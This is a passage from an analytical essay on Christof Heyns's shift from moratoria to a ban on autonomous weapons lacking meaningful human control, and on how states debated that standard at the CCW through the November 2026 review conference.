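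Neither reason fully answers the question. The civilians whom the better weapon would have spared also have a right to a dignified life, and they lose it entirely when they are killed. The argument about using people as a means concerns enemy soldiers, who are lawful targets and whom a human might have attacked anyway. The machine changes how they are selected for death, and Heyns had to show that this change was bad enough to outweigh civilian lives. He also said that the balance between life and dignity depends on the circumstances of each case, which is hard to reconcile with a general ban.

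In 2017 Heyns compared the ban with the prohibition of torture, which human rights law maintains even if torturing someone would save lives. He also cited Germany's Constitutional Court, which in 2006 struck down a law that let the defence minister order a hijacked airliner shot down, partly because of the dignity of the people on board. Both examples show that the law sometimes forbids an act even if it would save lives. But torture is unlawful by any method and the passengers were innocent, whereas soldiers may already kill enemy combatants. The examples therefore support Heyns only if letting a machine decide to kill is a serious wrong in itself.

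He had a better argument about the effects of a general rule. Soldiers sometimes spare people they could lawfully kill. Heyns gave the example of Franz Stigler, a German fighter pilot who escorted a damaged American bomber to safety in December 1943 instead of shooting it down. Machines that used force whenever the law allowed would kill people like that crew, so better aim might not mean fewer deaths overall. Heyns also returned to his 2013 worry that such weapons would weaken people's reasons to avoid war. Both points are reasons to doubt that the weapons would save lives in the long run, but they do not show what states should do if the weapons did save lives.

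### Dignity and the unguided shell

The case for the ban therefore depends heavily on dignity, and writers disagree about how far dignity can support it. Sharkey (2018) lists Heyns among those who use dignity to argue against autonomous weapons and the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher among the critics of such arguments. Birnbacher (2016), in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, describes dignity as an open idea that people extend in response to new threats, including technological ones. That leaves room for Heyns's use of it, but he still had to explain how autonomous weapons violate their victims' dignity in a way that other weapons do not.

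Unguided artillery is a hard comparison for Heyns because its victims cannot surrender to a shell or plead with it, and the gunners may never have seen them. He accepted in a footnote that people killed in war die the same way whether a human or a computer launches the rocket, and that only the decision-maker differs. Peter Asaro, a philosopher at The New School in New York, made a similar point at the ICRC meeting, saying that artillery crews do not consciously pick out everyone they hit, but a human still decides what to target and understands what the weapon may do.

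To the victim, death by shell is no more dignified than death by autonomous weapon. A person considered the shell attack, but even this difference is a matter of degree. An officer who sends a predictable autonomous weapon into a small area for ten minutes may know more about what it will hit than a gunner firing at a map reference, while an officer who releases one to search a region for targets for a week knows far less. The comparison supports Heyns's concern with time and place better than his claim that the machine reduces people to zeros and ones.

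Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, avoids the problem by arguing that killing by autonomous machines does not in itself undermine human dignity, but that people violate the dignity of the living when they delegate complex moral decisions to machines. Heyns had made a related point about the weapons' users. This argument does not depend on how the victim dies, but it is harder to defend when a weapon saves lives, because if it were not used, civilians would die so that other people could remain moral agents.

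*Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* offers a reason to keep the argument from dignity despite these problems. It recommends the principle that only humans should decide who dies in battle, because this principle is less open to "technological fixes" than other objections. A ban based on the machines' poor accuracy would lose its justification once they became accurate.

The best reply to the critics is that every killing should follow from a person's decision about that particular attack, and that this person should be able to justify it. This is a weaker claim than Heyns made, but his comparison with mandatory death sentences supports it. Human rights bodies object when a legislature decides in advance that everyone convicted of a certain crime must die, because a judge should consider each case. A programmer who decides in advance whom a weapon will kill, without knowing the circumstances,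 makes a similar mistake. This is a reason to value human judgement even when the victim cannot tell the difference, but it does not prove that such judgement is worth any number of civilian lives.

### Heyns's explanation of the change

Heyns told the CCW in 2015 that he had proposed a moratorium to give the debate time to develop and to let people, including himself, make up their minds. He now saw an emerging consensus, at least for armed conflict, that states should permit autonomous weapons under meaningful human control and ban the rest. On 14 April 2016 he called for the ban to cover policing as well.

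In his last report to the General Assembly, dated 2 September 2016 and excerpted in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Heyns described the moratorium as a temporary measure until someone found a principled way to separate acceptable autonomous weapons from unacceptable ones. The concept of meaningful human control had since provided such a way.

This account is fair, but it simplifies the history. The moratoria Heyns called for in 2013 were to last until states agreed on an international framework, and none existed in 2016. He seems to have treated a workable principle as reason enough to move on from the moratoria, and he did not say whether states should suspend their work in the meantime. He also recalled the moratorium as covering the weapons' development, which he had left off his 2013 list. Finding the principle did not settle everything either,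 since he already had it in May 2014, when he could not yet choose between life and dignity.

| | 2013 | 2015–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Lethal autonomous robotics | Autonomous weapons systems, including less-lethal ones |
| Weapons to be stopped | All LARs | Only those without meaningful human control |
| Remedy | National moratoria until states agree on a framework | A ban |
| A fully autonomous weapon that saves lives | Left open | Forbidden |

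Much of his thinking stayed the same. He had already written in 2013 that machines should not have power over human life, and he had never opposed all use of computers in targeting. He continued to doubt that fully autonomous weapons could comply with the law, so his support for a ban rested on legal concerns as well as dignity. He still wanted human rights and disarmament bodies to share the work. In his September 2016 report, he urged the Human Rights Council to follow the CCW's decision, due that December, on how to proceed.

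## How states and campaigners responded to meaningful human control

Governments took up the phrase "meaningful human control" almost as soon as the CCW began to discuss autonomous weapons, a year before Heyns proposed it there as the dividing line for a ban. The first expert meeting was held in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014. *Report on Activities* (Wareham 2014) gives the attendance as 87 nations in one place and 86 governments in another. Wareham, as the campaign's coordinator, had an interest in showing support for human control, but the report also summarises what each government said, and those summaries show a more mixed response than its overview does.

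### The expert meeting of May 2014

Five states called for a ban: Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan on the opening day, and Cuba on the last. Austria asked states to freeze current programmes and start no new ones.

According to the overview, most states that spoke stressed meaningful human control over targeting and attack decisions. It names Austria, Croatia, France, Germany, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Austria thought weapons without such control would break IHL, and the United Kingdom committed itself to keeping it over all weapons. Germany called such control important, but both Germany and Switzerland asked what it was. The Netherlands asked how international law could recognise it. Germany's ambassador, Michael Biontino, said in his summary of the technical session that there was wide agreement on keeping some human control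 but no clear definition of "what this control should look like".

The United States kept to the Pentagon's wording, "appropriate levels of human judgment". It objected that "meaningful human control" did not capture everything people do in developing and using a weapon. Humans set the criteria, test the system and decide when to deploy it, and the machine only checks whether what its sensors detect meets those criteria. On this view, a commander could exercise enough judgement well before the weapon found a target.

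No government said it was developing fully autonomous weapons, but Israel and the Czech Republic spoke of possible benefits. Israel argued that such weapons might comply with IHL better than soldiers because they would be more predictable and have no emotions. It wanted states to assess each system separately, and suggested that humans could limit a weapon to certain territory, targets or tasks and program it to wait for instructions when a situation was unclear. The Czech Republic expected the weapons to reduce military losses and fail less often, but it was willing to ban search-and-destroy missions with no human in the loop, as long as air defence stayed legal.

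Heyns spoke on 15 May alongside two other lawyers, Thilo Marauhn and Nils Melzer, and delegates questioned the panel as a whole. Brazil thought it would be hard to hold anyone criminally responsible and asked whether the weapons were a "paradigm shift". Australia asked about a commander's responsibility when an existing guided weapon misses its target. This was a useful challenge to Heyns because it suggested that the accountability problem might differ only in degree from one armies already had. Mexico agreed with him that human rights law mattered, since states might use the weapons outside armed conflict, and called for "a significant level of human control". The United States repeated that IHL was the relevant law.

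Marauhn placed responsibility at the launch of the attack. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) replied that the launch was not the final decision, because the machine would still have decisions to make. Heyns's later examples of weapons confined to a small area show that he never fully settled this question either.

### Why opponents of a ban could accept the phrase

Campaigners could use the phrase to say what a ban should cover. Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda* proposed prohibiting weapons over which meaningful human control was impossible, and cited Heyns's view that attacks by machines undermine dignity. This approach also avoided a long argument about how sophisticated a machine must be to count as autonomous. Argentina argued at the meeting that states should concentrate on human control because it was so difficult to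 define weapons that did not yet exist.

Governments that opposed a ban could accept the phrase "meaningful human control" because it set no minimum, so they could apply it to their existing practice without committing to anything new. Britain did roughly this. At the same meeting where it endorsed meaningful human control, it suggested that an autonomous weapon might be usable where no civilians were present, under close human oversight. In April 2015, the month Heyns asked the CCW for a ban, the Foreign Office rejected one. It told the Guardian that IHL already regulated the weapons sufficiently and that British weapons would always be under human oversight and control, a standard similar to Heyns's.

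The practical differences could be smaller than the differences over a ban. Israel's idea of limiting a weapon's territory and tasks in advance resembles the control "from the wider loop" that Heyns was prepared to consider by 2017. But Heyns wanted a rule prohibiting any weapon that failed the test, whereas Israel wanted case-by-case assessment.

Support for a ban grew while Heyns was making his case. By the campaign's count, the number of states in favour rose from five in May 2014 to 14 in April 2016 and 19 that December. None was a leading developer of military robots. Most of the new supporters were Latin American or African, and the campaign influenced their position at least as much as Heyns did.

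The CCW moved more cautiously. Its April 2016 expert meeting recommended further discussion of "appropriate human involvement", which was closer to the American wording than to Heyns's. In December the member states set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, but did not ask it to negotiate a treaty.

### Too vague to be law?

In May 2014, India called human control a "vague concept" that needed more discussion. Pakistan also called it vague, but because it feared that states would offer meaningful human control as a substitute for a ban. This vagueness was a serious problem for the position Heyns took a year later. He proposed to permit every autonomous weapon under meaningful human control, so a weak reading of the phrase would have permitted many autonomous weapons.

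Other critics thought existing law was enough. Melzer called it "adequate" for regulating the weapons. Matthew Waxman, who had criticised the moratorium, denied that compliance with IHL inherently requires human judgement. He also warned that a requirement of meaningful human control could cast doubt on many systems already in service. If he was right, the phrase must have some content, because those systems would have to meet a requirement that existing law does not impose.

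Paul Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, objected that armed forces want to take humans out of the loop mainly because events may move too fast or communications may fail. Programmers already had to decide whether an unmanned aircraft that lost contact should return home, switch to surveillance, attack fixed targets or defend itself. Scharre thought the phrase "meaningful human control" assumed an idealised world. But it can help with such choices, because a person could have approved a fixed target before contact was lost, while no human would have assessed a target that appeared later.

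Article 36, which had coined the phrase, tried to make it more precise. In April 2016 the organisation's Richard Moyes gave CCW delegates a longer set of elements than its 2013 paper had contained:

- The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent.
- Its users should have accurate information about the technology, the outcome they want and the setting in which they will use it.
- A person should judge and act in time, and be able to intervene in time.
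- Someone should be accountable to a certain standard.

A military lawyer could use these elements to ask how a weapon behaves when its sensors fail, or how long an operator has to stop it. The elements do not specify how predictable a weapon must be or how many seconds an operator needs, but IHL contains similar gaps. The rule of proportionality forbids "excessive" harm to civilians without giving a number, and states still treat it as law. Vagueness is therefore a better reason to develop the standard further than to abandon it.

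Waxman warned that any threshold of human control strict enough to exclude new weapons might also exclude some missile defences. The states that own those defences can block a CCW protocol. The ICRC proposed looking at how people control existing weapons that are autonomous in their "critical functions", such as selecting and attacking targets. That would keep the discussion practical and might reassure those states, but it could also lead states to treat current military practice as sufficient.

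### What human rights bodies did with the idea

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights adopted the phrase in November 2015, seven months after Heyns asked the CCW for a ban. Its General Comment No. 3, on the right to life, says that any machine autonomy in selecting human targets or using force should be "subject to meaningful human control". The Commission also interpreted the right to life as protecting a dignified life, an idea Heyns relied on in 2017. Heyns probably influenced the wording on weapons, which closely matches what he had been advocating as UN rapporteur.

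The UN Human Rights Committee's General Comment No. 36, adopted in October 2018, also concerns the right to life but does not use the phrase "meaningful human control". Heyns was one of the Committee's 18 members, but it had begun work on the comment before he joined. The Committee wrote that autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult legal and ethical questions, including about responsibility. In its view, states should not develop such weapons or put them into operation, in war or peace, unless it has been established that their use complies with the right to life and other international law.

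The Committee's position is nearer to Heyns's in 2013 than to his later one. Like his first report, it puts the burden of proof on those who want the weapons. A state that met this burden would be free to use them, whereas by 2015 Heyns wanted to forbid fully autonomous weapons even if they saved lives. The Committee went further than his 2013 moratorium by including development. Both comments carry considerable authority as interpretations of treaties, but neither binds states as a new treaty would.

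Human rights law remained contentious in the CCW. UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the UN, reported that at a session in August 2018 the United States and Russia objected to wording that would have let human rights law guide future work. At the same session, Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States opposed negotiating a treaty.

### The CCW's draft rules

In 2023 the CCW's members asked the Group of Governmental Experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, wrote a "rolling text" and revised it from session to session. It required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This compromise combined the Pentagon's "judgment" with the campaigners' "control" and replaced "meaningful" with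 "context-appropriate", which lets the necessary amount vary with the situation.

In September 2025 states were still debating what the new expression meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). At that month's session, 42 states, including France, Germany and 12 other NATO members, nevertheless declared the text ready for negotiation. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* pointed out that the United Kingdom did not join them, although it had repeatedly called the CCW its preferred forum.

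By the experts' last session, which opened on 31 August 2026, the draft said much more about control. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the main parts of paragraph 36:

- A responsible chain of command would oversee the weapon, so that a human could assess legal obligations and ethical considerations.
- Operators would limit the type of target, the scale and number of attacks, and the time and area in which the weapon could act.
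- Only a human could change the targets or the mission.
- Someone would be able to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

The ICRC (2026) valued these measures as practical guidance. It also supported a separate prohibition on using autonomous weapons whose effects the user could not anticipate and limit as IHL requires. Much of the list resembles Heyns's discussion of time, place and the chance to override a weapon. The list partly addresses the complaint about vagueness, but it sets no maximum area or duration.

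Human Rights Watch wanted stronger rules but did not ask states to hold out for them. In January, its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected to introducing the measures for preventing harm over a weapon's lifetime with the words "in addition to their legal obligations". Human Rights Watch feared that this wording would give those measures less weight than the rest of the text. In September it asked for "human" to apply to both "judgment" and "control". It also wanted references to human rights law and a prohibition on systems that target people, but said that these changes could wait for negotiations.

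The proposed prohibition on targeting people is stricter than anything Heyns asked for. He thought humans might have meaningful control over a weapon sent into a building to find and kill a particular commander.

The experts adopted their report in the early hours of 5 September, after Russia, the United States and some others insisted on changes. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text still affirmed that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and kept restrictions on systems that cannot comply. But it no longer mentioned design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, and its scope had narrowed from international law in general to IHL. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarised a Washington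 Post investigation, says Russia and the United States also forced out a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI.

These cuts removed several elements of Article 36's explanation of control. An operator can hardly exercise good judgement over an unpredictable weapon, and predictability depends largely on design.

Türkiye also stated for the record that the references to control and judgement set no legal standard beyond existing international humanitarian law. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate added that they should not be read as requiring constant, direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Heyns would probably have agreed that such constant control is unnecessary, since he accepted computers that fired at targets humans had chosen. But if the references added nothing to existing law, meaningful human control would lose the purpose he gave it.

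Even so, Human Rights Watch considered the report a sufficient basis for a treaty. It counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties.

### The decision of 21 November 2026

At the CCW's review conference that November, states had to decide what to do with the experts' work. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations, and a clear majority initially backed a binding protocol by 2028.

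Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that advocates a treaty, follows the drafting hour by hour in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) and blames both countries for the result. By Thursday evening every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On the last night, supporters of a treaty gave up the word "protocol" to try to win the two countries over. At about two in the morning the text still proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected both to negotiating and to mentioning prohibitions and restrictions. By 3.30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

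States agreed to develop an instrument within two years without deciding whether it would be binding. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report, said that around 100 countries supported binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

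The campaigners' description is more accurate for anyone who wants a ban. The decision allows states to write prohibitions later, and for the first time it commits the CCW to producing some kind of instrument on these weapons, but any member can still block the result. Løvold concluded that states serious about regulation would have to go elsewhere. In 2025 Stop Killer Robots had already urged states to use the General Assembly, where opponents cannot veto a resolution, to pursue a treaty requiring meaningful human control.

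### How far the text follows Heyns

Like Heyns's later position, the experts' report restricts some autonomous weapons without condemning all of them, and makes human control central to the distinction. It falls short of his position most clearly in its reasons for requiring that control.

The report treats human control as necessary for complying with the law, which addresses Heyns's question of whether machines "can do it". With ethical considerations removed, the report barely addresses his other question, whether they should. A government could argue that a machine that reliably complied with IHL on its own would no longer need human control. Heyns wanted to keep human control even then. The text also leaves out policing, because it concerns lethal weapons and, after the September changes, only IHL.

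Heyns's contribution to the text's emphasis on control is harder to judge. In 2014 Austria cited the questions raised in his first report, and Reaching Critical Will used his argument from dignity. But Wareham wrote that the campaign made human control a central message at Article 36's suggestion, and many states had endorsed the idea before Heyns proposed a ban based on it. Neither Løvold nor Human Rights Watch mentions him in describing the 2026 negotiations. His influence is easier to see in the African Commission's comment, which adopted his standard and his understanding of the right to life, than in the CCW text, from which governments removed ethics and human rights law.
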